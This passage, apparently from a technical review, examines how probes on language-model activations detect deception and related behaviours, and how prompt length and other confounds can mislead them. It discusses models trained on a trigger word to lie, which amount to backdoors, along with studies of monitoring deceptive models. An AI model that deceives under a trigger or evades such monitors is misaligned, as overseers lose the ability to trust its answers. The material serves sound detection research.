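In GPT-OSS-20B, changing only the prompt changed the probe's output as much as changing the label did. Without the same-label pairs for comparison, the scores of 0.673 and 0.682 would have looked like modest success at detecting deception. The same-label results were closer to chance in Qwen3-32B, so the prompt does not account for the whole effect in that model.

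Neither model's probes passed a second test, however, in which Asad and colleagues scored the same pairs with 100 random directions in place of the probe. For pairs with one deceptive answer, the 95th percentile of the random scores was 0.728 in Qwen3-32B and 0.822 in GPT-OSS-20B, above all four probe scores. They explain that a few strong components dominate the averaged activations, and that the strongest tracks response length. A random direction can therefore separate the answers if their lengths differ. They conclude that they have no evidence that the recognition signal is active while the models write.

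Same-label pairs also have a selection problem. They include scenarios where the model refused to give the false answer and others where it deceived without being asked to. The prompt may affect the activations differently in scenarios where the model simply follows instructions, so the pairs give only a rough estimate of the prompt's effect in those scenarios.

### A knowing liar and a naive liar

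Another design keeps the prompt and the wrong answer fixed and changes the model's training. One model has learned the right answer but gives the wrong one under certain conditions, while the other has learned only the wrong answer. If a detector separates the two models, it cannot be doing so because the answer is false, since both give the same false answer.

Nyoma tried this with two sizes of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. The knowing liar learned to answer questions correctly, but wrongly when a trigger word came before the question. The naive liar learned the same wrong answers without a trigger. Nyoma compared their residual rank, which measures how much of the activations' strength lies outside the eight strongest patterns.

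| Model and behaviour | Trigger in prompt | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing liar, answering correctly | No | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Knowing liar, answering wrongly | Yes | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar, answering wrongly | No | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The knowing liar's wrong answers had more than twice the residual rank of the naive liar's. Nyoma attributes this to a conflict between the lie and the model's knowledge of the truth. But the prompts also differed, because only the knowing liar's wrong answers followed the trigger. The two conditions without the trigger had almost the same residual rank, so the trigger alone could explain the difference.

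The extra tokens could contribute to such an effect, because residual rank is very sensitive to length in short texts. In Nyoma's format, a question about the capital of France takes about 11 tokens. If the trigger adds three and all the patterns are equally strong, residual rank rises from 1 − 8/11, or 0.27, to 1 − 8/14, or 0.43. Nyoma's padding test used a different model and role-play prompts, so it does not show whether the extra tokens matter here. A better experiment would train the naive liar to answer wrongly both with and without the trigger, then test it with the trigger too. The prompts and answers would then be identical, and only the training would differ.

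Even then, the detector might respond to some other effect of the training. The researcher can check this by scoring both models on ordinary questions that they answer truthfully. If the detector still separates the models, it is picking up which model is answering rather than whether the answer is a lie.

A naive liar controls for falsehood but not for uncertainty, since training may make it confident in its wrong answers. In Nyoma's results for Phi-3-mini, hallucinations had an average residual rank of 0.198, more than two-fifths of the way from honest answers to lies. This comparison is rough because the hallucinations were answers to different questions.

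It is also uncertain whether a model trained on a trigger is a knowing liar. Asad and colleagues tested larger models that other researchers had trained to give false answers when a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. Two of these models, based on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average. In four other combinations of model and cue, the average was between 45% and 60%. When openly instructed to give false answers, models rated those answers as only 5% to 12% likely to be true on average. Self-reports do not establish what a model believes, but these suggest that training on a trigger can teach a model a second answer that it treats as true. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that such a model still represents the truth when the trigger is present.

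## Removing nuisance features by regression

The same-prompt control needs prompts on which the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and length matching needs honest and deceptive prompts of similar length. If a dataset has neither, a researcher can adjust the activations instead. The researcher uses regression to estimate how much each activation value changes with length, subtracts the part predicted by length, and checks whether a probe still works on the remainder. This method, called residualisation, can adjust for several nuisance features at once.

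### How the subtraction works

Residualisation treats each number in an activation separately. Using only the training fold, the researcher fits a least-squares regression that predicts that number from the nuisance features. They then subtract the prediction from the actual value in both the training and test folds, which leaves the residuals. They train a new probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

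Suppose four training prompts have 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens, and one activation has values of 1.2, 1.8, 2.8 and 4.2 on them. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.1 per token and an intercept of zero, so it predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The residuals are 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. For a test prompt with 50 tokens, the same line predicts 5, so an activation of 5.3 has a residual of 0.3.

For the whole dataset, let *H* be a table with one row per example and one column per activation value. Let *Z* have the same rows, with a column of ones and a column for each nuisance feature. A category such as the source dataset enters *Z* as columns of zeros and ones. Then

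B = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀH

H′ = H − ZB

where *B* holds the regression coefficients. The test fold uses its own *H* and *Z* but the training fold's *B*, because fitting *B* on all the data would let the test examples influence the correction.

The researcher has to train a new probe on the residuals to find out what they contain. Applying the old weights *w* to them would only add a linear function of length to each score. Two prompts of equal length would keep their order, so a comparison on exact-length pairs would give the same result before and after the correction.

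The researcher reports scores for the raw probe, the residualised probe and a classifier given only the nuisance features. The classifier's score shows how much there was to correct. When Glover residualised for length in the study of uninstructed deception, the four models' probes still scored 0.86 to 0.96, about as well as before. Length alone had been a weak predictor, so a large fall would have been surprising.

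### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

The theorem behind this method takes its name from the economists Ragnar Frisch, Frederick Waugh and Michael Lovell. Suppose a researcher uses least squares to predict the label *y* (1 for a lie, 0 for an honest answer) from the nuisance features and the activations together:

y = Zα + Hβ + e

Here *α* and *β* are the fitted coefficients and *e* is the remaining error. By the theorem, regressing *y* on *Z* and then regressing the residuals on *H′* gives the same *β*.

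To prove this, let *M* be the operation of subtracting the least-squares prediction from *Z*, so that MH = H′. Applying *M* to both sides of y = Hβ + Zα + e removes Zα, because *Z* predicts itself perfectly. It leaves *e* unchanged, because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so My = H′β + e. Since *H′* is a combination of *H* and *Z*, *e* is also uncorrelated with *H′*, which is the condition that defines a least-squares fit. When the activations have more values than there are examples, *β* is not unique, but the argument holds for every solution.

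The full model's prediction also splits neatly into two parts:

Zα + Hβ = (prediction from Z alone) + H′β

The score *H′β* is therefore what the activations add to the best least-squares prediction from the nuisance features.

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds in any dataset, whether length is a confound, a cause of the behaviour or a consequence of it. But it holds only for least squares, and most probes use logistic regression. Logistic regression amounts to a weighted least-squares fit in which an example with predicted probability *p* has weight p(1 − p), so uncertain examples count most. These weights depend on the final fit. Ordinary residualisation weights all examples equally, so a logistic probe trained on *H′* does not generally get the *β* that a joint logistic fit would give. A researcher can get the joint *β* by giving the logistic regression both *Z* and *H′* as inputs.

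Residualisation makes every linear score uncorrelated with length in the training data, but this does not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image embeddings, that two groups with equal average scores can still have an AUROC other than 0.5. Suppose four short prompts all score 1, while four long ones score 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both groups average 1, but the short prompt scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

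### Subtracting length, removing a direction and erasing a concept

Two other operations resemble residualisation and sometimes go by the same name. Let *b* be the change in the average activation per extra token, and let *u* be the weights that best predict length from the activations. *b* and *u* usually point in different directions. With length *z* and activation *h* both measured from their averages, the operations are as follows.

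| Operation | Corrected activation | Needs the length of new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting fitted values | h − zb | Yes |
| Projecting out the direction that predicts length | h − (u·h)u / (u·u) | No |
| Linear concept erasure (LEACE) | h − (u·h)b / (u·b) | No |

Suppose prompt length has a standard deviation of 10 tokens, and two activation values each equal the length plus independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Both values rise by 1 per token, so *b* is (1, 1). The first is less noisy, so the best prediction of length gives it four times the weight, and *u* is proportional to (4, 1).

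Subtracting the true length leaves the two noise terms, which in a real model would include any information about the behaviour. Projecting out *u* leaves only the first value minus four times the second, which equals −3 times the length plus noise and has a correlation of −0.97 with length. The projection removes the best predictor of length but leaves another that is almost as good. LEACE estimates the length from the activations, as four-fifths of the first value plus one-fifth of the second, and subtracts the estimate from both. What remains is proportional to the difference between the two values, in which length cancels out.

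Subtracting fitted values discards the least information, but a monitor can use it only when the nuisance feature's value is available. This is true of prompt length but not of the final length of an answer that the model is still writing. LEACE avoids this problem by using an estimate of the feature, but it also removes anything else that the estimate contains.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a category, such as "short" or "long", better than a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every category has the same average activation. The "if" direction uses Jensen's inequality. A linear classifier's average loss on a category is at least its loss at the category's average activation, so if all the averages coincide, a constant output does at least as well. Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the category.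 Among the affine transformations that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. With several categories, it rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the categories, and reverses the rescaling.

Erasing token count gives a weaker guarantee than erasing a category, because token count is a number. Zero covariance means that a least-squares regression can't predict the count better than guessing its average would, but a classifier might still detect whether a text has over 100 tokens. Sorting the lengths into bins and erasing the bins extends the guarantee to those bins.

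The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues note that a logistic probe fitted to optimality on the same data must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so this result does not show that the erasure works on new examples. Researchers should instead test whether a probe can predict length on held-out data.

Even when the held-out score is near 0.5, activations can still carry information about length within each class. Suppose lies are mostly long and honest answers mostly short, and erasure has given long and short prompts the same average activation. If length made no difference to the average within either class, the overall averages could match only if lies and honest answers also had the same average. Any erasure that leaves a linear sign of lying must therefore leave length partly readable among the lies, among the honest answers, or both. He and colleagues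 prove the general result for any two associated yes-or-no labels. When they applied LEACE to pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the erased attribute was still detectable within classes for all four vision models they tested.

### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) illustrates the full procedure. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems and passed the tests on 40.1% of them on its first attempt. Di Cicco trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, to predict whether that attempt would pass.

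Di Cicco used nested cross-validation, splitting the problems at random 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Within each training set, Di Cicco chose the layer and regularisation strength by five-fold cross-validation, so the test problems did not influence either choice. For the residualised probe, Di Cicco regressed each of the 2,560 activation values on the number of prompt tokens separately for each split.

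| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, raw activations | 0.881 |
| Probe, residualised activations | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, multilayer perceptron | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

Residualisation lowered the probe's score by 0.039, about a tenth of its margin over chance. The three nonlinear classifiers did no better than logistic regression, so linearity alone does not explain the length baseline's low score.

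Di Cicco emphasises that the residualised probe beats the length baseline by about 0.19. This test is stricter than necessary, because the correction has already removed the linear effect of length. A residualised score of 0.60 would be below the baseline but could still reflect information that length lacks. The residualised probe should therefore be compared mainly with chance (0.5), and the length baseline is the natural comparison for the raw probe.

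The reported margins of error, about 0.01, measure variation between splits of the same 444 problems. For a new set of problems, a standard formula gives a margin nearer 0.035 for the raw score. The residualised probe would remain far above chance even with that margin.

The signal that survived goes beyond the linear effect of prompt length on the activations. The regression does not remove features left out of *Z*, except to the extent that length predicts them. Because the problems ranged from easy to hard, a probe that estimated difficulty from the subject or wording would predict failure well. Adding the difficulty ratings to *Z* and comparing the probe with a text baseline would test this explanation.

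The probe could also be predicting how long the program will be. Di Cicco capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so a longer program would have been cut off and would probably have failed. Merzouk and colleagues showed that activations at the end of a prompt partly predict the length of the answer, and subtracting the effect of prompt length might not remove that information. A probe that works this way could still be used to save computation by skipping hopeless attempts, but its accuracy would be weak evidence that the model represents whether its code is correct.

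The drop of 0.039 is also hard to interpret. If a behaviour shifts an activation value by a fixed amount, and the label has a correlation of *ρ* with length, residualising for length multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − *ρ*². The difference shrinks by 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and by 81% at 0.9, even if length has no effect of its own on the activations. Hard problems may need longer descriptions, in which case removing length also removed some real evidence about difficulty. When a nuisance feature coincides with the label, as the role-play template does in Nyoma's data, the correlation is 1 and residualising leaves a linear probe with nothing to learn, even if the activations contain a sign of lying.

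### Sound methods and misplaced jargon

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used direction removal in a study of how models weigh conflicting sources. The models read a workplace discussion in which one analyst supported an estimate either with a suitable method or with technical jargon that did not fit the task. Pradhan and Goley trained a probe at the last prompt token to tell these two cases apart in one subject area and tested it in another. For OLMo 3.1 32B, AUROC averaged 0.92 across the six combinations of training and test area.

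The prompts with misplaced jargon were shorter in all three areas, by 5 tokens in venture capital, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health. Length alone identified them with a pooled within-area AUROC of 0.81. Pradhan and Goley therefore fitted a regression to predict length from the activations, projected out the resulting direction, and retrained the probes. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.79.

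| Training area | Test area | Length alone in test area | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.853 | 0.980 | 0.80 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.853 | 0.975 | 0.79 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.72 |
| Marketing | Public health | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.77 |
| Marketing | Venture capital | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.91 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.485 | 0.828 | 0.73 |

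Pradhan and Goley call these activations residualised, but they were produced by projecting out *u*, which may leave information about length in other directions. The score of 0.79 is therefore weaker evidence against length as an explanation than it would be if fitted values had been subtracted. Training a probe to predict length from the projected activations would show how much of that information remained.

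The results for separate areas are more informative than the average. The AUROC fell by 0.18 to 0.21 in every test area where length predicted the class, which suggests that the original probes made some use of length. In venture capital, where length predicted the class no better than chance, one probe improved and the other lost about 0.10. The probes' scores in this area before any correction, 0.836 and 0.828, are better evidence that they detect more than length.

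Pradhan and Goley then repeated the removal for jargon density, the share of words on a list of 39 technical terms. The average rose for Qwen 32B, from 0.830 to 0.927, and fell slightly for OLMo, from 0.917 to 0.890. The rise is possible because the feature's relation to the label changes between areas. Misplaced jargon had higher density in venture capital and marketing, but lower density in public health. A classifier trained on density alone therefore ranked the classes in the wrong order in four of the six combinations. For Qwen, removing density raised the AUROC of the probe trained on public health and tested on venture capital from 0.578 to 0.994.

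Some large losses are not visible in the averages. OLMo's score for transfer from venture capital to marketing, where density points the same way, fell from 0.980 to 0.662. Pradhan and Goley also acknowledge that removing one direction does not deal with related features, such as punctuation or the number of sentences.

### Token count and the KV cache

Correcting for token count is particularly important when a detector summarises a whole table of internal values, because the table grows with the text. Edrington, Lyra and Watson make the strongest claims for such a detector in a self-published preprint on Zenodo, which does not peer-review submissions. They computed the singular values of the keys in the KV cache in more than 5,600 trials across 16 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They report that these values distinguish deception, confabulation, sycophancy and refusal within a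 model, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.995 after Frisch-Waugh-Lovell residualisation against token count.

The measure they found most consistent across types of model was spectral entropy. In its usual form, this divides each singular value by their sum to get shares *pᵢ*, then computes

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy reaches its maximum, log *n*, when all *n* shares are equal. This maximum is 3.7 for 40 tokens and 4.4 for 80, so uncorrected values from texts of different lengths are not comparable. Because the maximum grows logarithmically with length, a straight-line correction can only approximate it.

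Even a perfect correction for token count would leave differences in wording and layout between prompts that elicit deception and prompts that elicit ordinary answers. These differences can also change the singular values, so showing that the cache reveals deception requires the same-prompt control as well as the regression.

Another preprint on the KV cache, *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, gives a more specific reason for caution. Nine of 16 differences between personas survived the standard linear correction for length, but every AUROC fell below 0.55 once the correction allowed the effect of length to differ between the groups.

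## When the regression correction gives a wrong answer

Even when the arithmetic is correct, a regression correction can leave a confound in place or remove a real sign of the behaviour. Both errors depend on which terms the researcher puts in the regression and which examples they fit it to.

### Curved effects of length

Suppose an activation value equals the square of the prompt's length in tokens, divided by 100, so it depends only on length. Class A has prompts of 10 and 40 tokens, and class B has prompts of 20 and 30. Length and the raw activation value both have an AUROC of 0.5. The least-squares line fitted to the four points predicts an activation value of half the length, minus 5.

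| Tokens | Class | Value | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 20 | B | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 30 | B | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 40 | A | 16 | 15 | +1 |

After the correction, the value separates the classes perfectly. The regression line is too low for the shortest and longest prompts and too high for those in between, so the residuals are positive for the first group and negative for the second. A researcher who saw the AUROC rise from 0.5 to 1 might conclude that subtracting length had uncovered a sign of the behaviour. Cross-validation would not reveal the error, because the test prompts follow the same curve. Adding length squared to the regression makes all four residuals zero.

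The effect of length may not be quadratic. The maximum spectral entropy of a KV cache, for example, grows with the logarithm of length. Dividing length into bins lets the regression fit almost any shape, but requires estimating more coefficients. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, a brain-imaging study, corrects for squared age and for products of sex and age. Those products let the effect of age differ between the sexes, which is harmless because sex is a nuisance variable there, not the label.

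### A different slope for each class

Suppose classes A and B both have texts of 10, 20 and 30 tokens. A's scores are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and B's are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.36. B's scores are higher at every length, so length can't explain the difference.

A single line fitted to both classes has a slope of 0.011 per token. Subtracting this line leaves residuals of −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 for A and +0.01, +0.02 and +0.03 for B, which separate the classes perfectly. If the researcher instead fits a separate line to each class, the slopes are 0.010 and 0.012 and every residual is zero. The AUROC then falls to 0.5, as if length explained all of the separation between the classes.

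With a separate line for each class, the researcher would need to know a new text's class to choose the line that corrects it, but the detector is meant to predict that class. Separate lines also remove any constant difference between the classes. For example, adding 100 to every B score would raise B's line by 100 and leave the residuals at zero.

Fitting the line to class A alone and subtracting it from both classes avoids this. A's residuals are then zero and B's are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the same line can be subtracted from the scores of new texts whose class is unknown. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, mention brain-imaging studies that use this method, but object that it doesn't show which source of information the classifier uses. In the example, B's corrected scores still rise with length. The method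 also extrapolates if B's texts are longer than any of A's.

### Personas in the KV cache

Group-specific slopes produced the reversal in *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*. The researchers gave three models system prompts at five levels of persona intensity, from a neutral baseline to a full character voice, and computed measures from the singular values of the KV cache. Nine differences survived the linear correction, the largest at 2.83 standard deviations, but no AUROC reached 0.55 when the correction allowed each group its own slope. The researchers attribute all the original effects to the difference in slopes.

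For two groups, a regression of this kind has the form

value = β₀ + β₁L + β₂g + β₃gL + e

where *L* is length, *g* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and *e* is the remaining error. If the correction subtracted every term except *e*, it gave both groups an average of exactly zero. A score near chance was then almost inevitable, whatever the cache contained.

If it subtracted only the two length terms, β₂*g* remained. But β₂ is the gap between the groups' lines at a length of zero tokens, where there is no text to compare. In the example with classes A and B, that gap is zero. If the researcher instead measures length from its average of 20 tokens, the same procedure leaves every A score at 0.20 and every B score at 0.24. This arbitrary choice of starting point changes the AUROC from 0.5 to 1. Under either version, scores below 0.55 do not show that the caches are alike for texts of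 equal length.

The personas may not be what causes the slopes to differ. A measure that follows the natural logarithm of length rises by 0.69 between 20 and 40 tokens, and by the same amount between 80 and 160. If baseline answers fall in the shorter range and persona answers in the longer one, the baseline slope is four times as steep, even though the same curve describes both groups. Fitting one curve to all the answers, without using the labels, would correct for this, provided that the two groups' lengths overlap.

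The researchers report that one finding survived. The kurtosis of the singular values during generation, minus its value for the prompt, rose with persona intensity, with a rank correlation of 0.672. Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a distribution. The neutral level and level 2 differed by 1.41 standard deviations. The researchers had also corrected an inconsistency in how they extracted features in different arms of the experiment, which had produced a false result.

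The kurtosis effect is reported as separate from the effects of wordiness, but kurtosis isn't automatically independent of length. Its largest possible value rises with the number of singular values, from about 38 for 40 values to about 78 for 80. The finding also needs confirmation on new data, because it came from a fourth stage of analysis, after earlier results had not held up. The most useful test would compare answers of equal length across the five levels, although the system prompts would still differ in wording.

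### When the correction contains the label

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning. It used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

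They then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, to remove three features from the activations: the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. A new probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

The fall was inevitable because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Regressing an activation on the source benchmark subtracts the average for that benchmark, which is also the average for that kind of reasoning. If an activation value were 1 whenever the model deduced and 0 otherwise, its average would be 1 for LogiQA and 0 for the other two, and the correction would turn every value into zero. A model that perfectly represented its reasoning mode would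 therefore give the same result as one that represented only the format.

The study shows that the probe's 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes, since a probe trained to name the benchmark would be the same probe. It does not show that there is no sign of reasoning mode. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that removing the source may also remove genuine signal, and they leave testing a correction that leaves out the source to future work. That test would be informative only if accuracy collapsed. If accuracy stayed high, differences in subject and vocabulary could explain it, because the probe also separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when both had four options.

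They report that in another control, a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3%, which is chance. They take this as evidence that the feature is easy to exploit, but the figure is implausible. All αNLI questions have two options and all the others have four, so a working classifier would classify all 250 αNLI questions and half of the remaining 500 correctly, or 67% in total.

Two further experiments support the stronger claim only weakly. In one, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each reasoning mode and picked the most similar. The pick matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time, which they call only slightly above chance (33.3%). They infer that the model reasons in much the same way on all three tasks. But by their own criterion, agreement significantly above chance would mean that the model adapts its strategy, and 42.5%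 is nearly five standard errors above chance even counting only the 645 or so questions the model answered correctly. The result is poor evidence for either view, because subject matter could also raise the similarity.

In the other experiment, they pushed the model's activations in the direction from one mode's average to another's while it retried questions it had got wrong. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% after pushes in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. The test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

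A better dataset would present all three kinds of reasoning in the same format and on the same subjects.

### Correcting for a consequence of the behaviour

If lying makes an answer longer, correcting for answer length can discard evidence of the lie. It can also make an activation unrelated to lying look like a lie detector.

Suppose an honest answer to an easy question takes 20 tokens, and lying and difficulty each add 20. One activation value is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, whether or not the model lies. Regressing this value on answer length gives a slope of 0.025 per token.

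| Answer | Tokens | Activation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, easy question | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, hard question | 40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lie, easy question | 40 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lie, hard question | 60 | 1 | 0 |

The raw activation has an AUROC of 0.5. After the correction, lies tend to score lower than honest answers, and a probe that reverses the sign has an AUROC of 0.875. The residual is low when an answer is longer than the question's difficulty explains, and in this example the only other reason for a long answer is lying. So the probe uses length information that the researcher added through the correction.

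Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes meet in the variable that the researcher holds fixed. Matching answers by length does not avoid it. The only pair in the table matched by length, at 40 tokens, compares an honest answer to a hard question with a lie about an easy one. Controlling for prompt length is less risky, because the prompt exists before the model lies, unless the researcher kept only prompts that had elicited lies. In that case, the selection depends on the behaviour.

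### Fitting the correction on all the data

Brain researchers met these problems before people began to probe language models. When they predict a label from brain data, which they call "decoding", they often use regression to remove confounds from each measurement. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict gender from brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size, which by itself predicted gender well. When they fitted the correction on everyone before dividing the data into folds, the score fell significantly below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. Fitting it on the training fold only gave a lower score than no correction, but one that was significantly above chance in every analysis.

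The problem also appeared in a simulation of 100 cases whose features were random numbers unrelated to the label. A valid procedure should be right about half the time on such data. When the correction was fitted on all the data, accuracy fell as the confound's correlation with the label rose and as the number of features grew, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. Fitting the correction within each fold kept accuracy at chance in every condition.

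Regression correction can make a classifier wrong every time. If the confound matches the label, fitting the regression on all the data makes each class's corrected values average exactly zero on every feature. Suppose class A has ten cases, and the two in the test fold have values that add up to 2 on one feature. The eight training cases must then add up to −2, so the classifier learns that A tends to be negative on that feature, while the test cases are positive on average. Each feature shifts the prediction slightly towards the wrong class, and with 1,000 features these shifts add up to a reliable error.

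An activation often has several thousand values, so this bias can be large for probes. It makes the correction seem more destructive than it is, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a probe had detected only length. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this has happened in brain research. In one earlier study, researchers could no longer decode which rule a person was following after they removed reaction time from the whole dataset. A later study controlled for reaction time in another way and found that the rule could be decoded in many brain areas.

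Snoek and colleagues also tried discarding people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender. For grey matter, this left 117 of the 217 people, and the score rose in much of that analysis. They explain the rise with a simulated dataset, chosen from 1,000 because it showed the effect most clearly. On that dataset, accuracy increased from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong but only 20% of the retained ones. Discarding prompts to match lengths could inflate a probe's score in the same way, so a researcher who does this should also score the probe on the discarded prompts.

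### Confound leakage

Snoek and colleagues, who used a linear classifier, conclude that correction within each fold is the only one of these methods that controls for confounds properly. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, also fitted the correction within each fold, but found that nonlinear classifiers can recover the confound from the corrected data.

In their most extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues used the label itself as the confound, so a proper correction should have removed all information about the label from the features. On data about which bank customers would open a deposit account, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 before the correction and 0.98 after it. The correction barely changed the features, which had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. Hamdan and colleagues then shuffled the features so that they held no information about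 the customers. The tree's AUROC was 0.52 on the shuffled features and 0.98 after the correction.

Subtracting each class's average can reveal the class, because the amount subtracted differs between classes. Suppose a yes-or-no feature equals 1 for 50% of honest answers and 52% of lies, so its AUROC is 0.51. After the subtraction, the honest values are −0.50 and 0.50, and the lies are −0.52 and 0.48. Each of the four values now belongs to only one class, and a decision tree can separate the classes with three cut-offs. A linear probe can't do this with a single feature, because the classes alternate along the scale.

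Across ten standard datasets, the correction raised the performance of decision trees on eight, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and a nonlinear support vector machine on five. With simulated confounds correlated with the label at 0.2 to 0.8, performance rose on five of the ten. Skewed and rounded features are especially vulnerable. In one simulation, a random feature rounded to one decimal place explained none of the variation in an unrelated target, but explained 70% of it after a correction that used the target as the confound.

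In a realistic case, a random forest diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from recordings of 126 people's speech, described by 6,016 features, with an AUROC of 0.71. Correcting for age, sex, education and depression score raised this to 0.86, and correcting for depression alone raised it to 0.91. With the speech features shuffled, the depression correction still gave 0.84. Diagnosis correlated with depression at 0.61, so the correction had in effect leaked each person's depression score into the features.

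Hamdan and colleagues think that linear models, which include most activation probes, are probably not affected. Random forests and small neural networks trained on activations are at more risk, particularly because language models often compute in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, where numbers between 1 and 2 come in steps of 1/128. Subtracting a more precise prediction moves each value off those steps by an amount that depends on the nuisance feature. None of these studies tested whether a probe can exploit this, but the rounding simulation suggests that it might.

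### A diagnostic for each failure

*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* trains classifiers before and after each correction to predict the label from the brain data, the confounds from the brain data, and the label from the confounds. The same tests are useful for activations. The correction can't give an informative answer if the confounds predict the label perfectly, and it is incomplete if a nonlinear classifier can still predict length from held-out residuals.

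Two tests with artificial data catch most of the other failures. In a noise test, the researcher shuffles the activations across examples, keeps the real labels and nuisance features, and reruns the whole procedure several times. The average AUROC should be 0.5. In a planted-signal test, the researcher adds a known shift to the activations of one class and checks whether the corrected probe detects it. With Sahoo and colleagues' correction, even a very large shift would almost disappear.

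| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Curved length effect | Add squared length or length bins to the regression | The probe's score changes substantially |
| Class-specific slopes | Compare the classes at several equal lengths | A consistent difference, although the corrected score is at chance |
| Nuisance feature that matches the label | Plant a known shift in one class | The corrected probe can't detect the shift |
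| Consequence of the behaviour | Repeat with only features that were fixed before the answer | The result depends on including answer length |
| Correction fitted on all the data | Run the noise test | AUROC below 0.5 |
| Confound leakage | Run the noise test with the same nonlinear classifier | AUROC above 0.5 |

The noise test can miss leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, a feature was related to the target only through a confound, yet the correction raised the share of variation explained from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffled features explained about zero after the correction, so the noise test did not detect the leakage. Hamdan and colleagues therefore also train the classifier on the regression's predictions, which contain only the nuisance information. These predictions explained 0.51 of the variation, more than the raw feature did, and they treat such a result as direct evidence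 of leakage.

That inference isn't always right. Suppose lying raises an activation by 2, every ten tokens lower it by 1, and lies are on average 20 tokens longer. The two effects cancel in the raw activation, so length predicts lying better than the activation does. Correcting for length then reveals a real sign of lying, but the test would wrongly flag it as leakage. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out leakage. If a score rises after correction, a sensible next step is to repeat the analysis with a linear probe. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids the need to correct for prompt features.

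## Testing whether the detector has memorised its examples

A probe can also score well by memorising individual training examples, even if no single nuisance feature separates the classes. Linear probes can do this easily because activations have so many dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, unless the points lie on one line. More generally, a linear probe on *d* activation values can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 examples, provided that no example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1.

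Suppose a probe is trained on 200 examples with 4,096 activation values each. To score every lie +1 and every honest answer −1, its 4,096 weights and one constant must satisfy 200 equations. If the activation vectors are in general position, these equations have a solution for any labels, so the probe would reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations reflect lying.

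### Keeping related examples together

Held-out examples reveal memorisation only if they are really new. Suppose a dataset has 20 scenarios, half of which make the model lie, with ten paraphrases of each. The researcher assigns each of the 200 prompts to the test set with probability 0.2. The chance that a test prompt has none of the nine other paraphrases of its scenario in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

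If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of a scenario about a seller hiding a fault in a car, and about eight of them are in the training set, the probe learns to label prompts about this car as deceptive. It can then classify the rest, in the test set, correctly without detecting deception. A grouped split prevents this by putting all ten paraphrases in either the training set or the test set.

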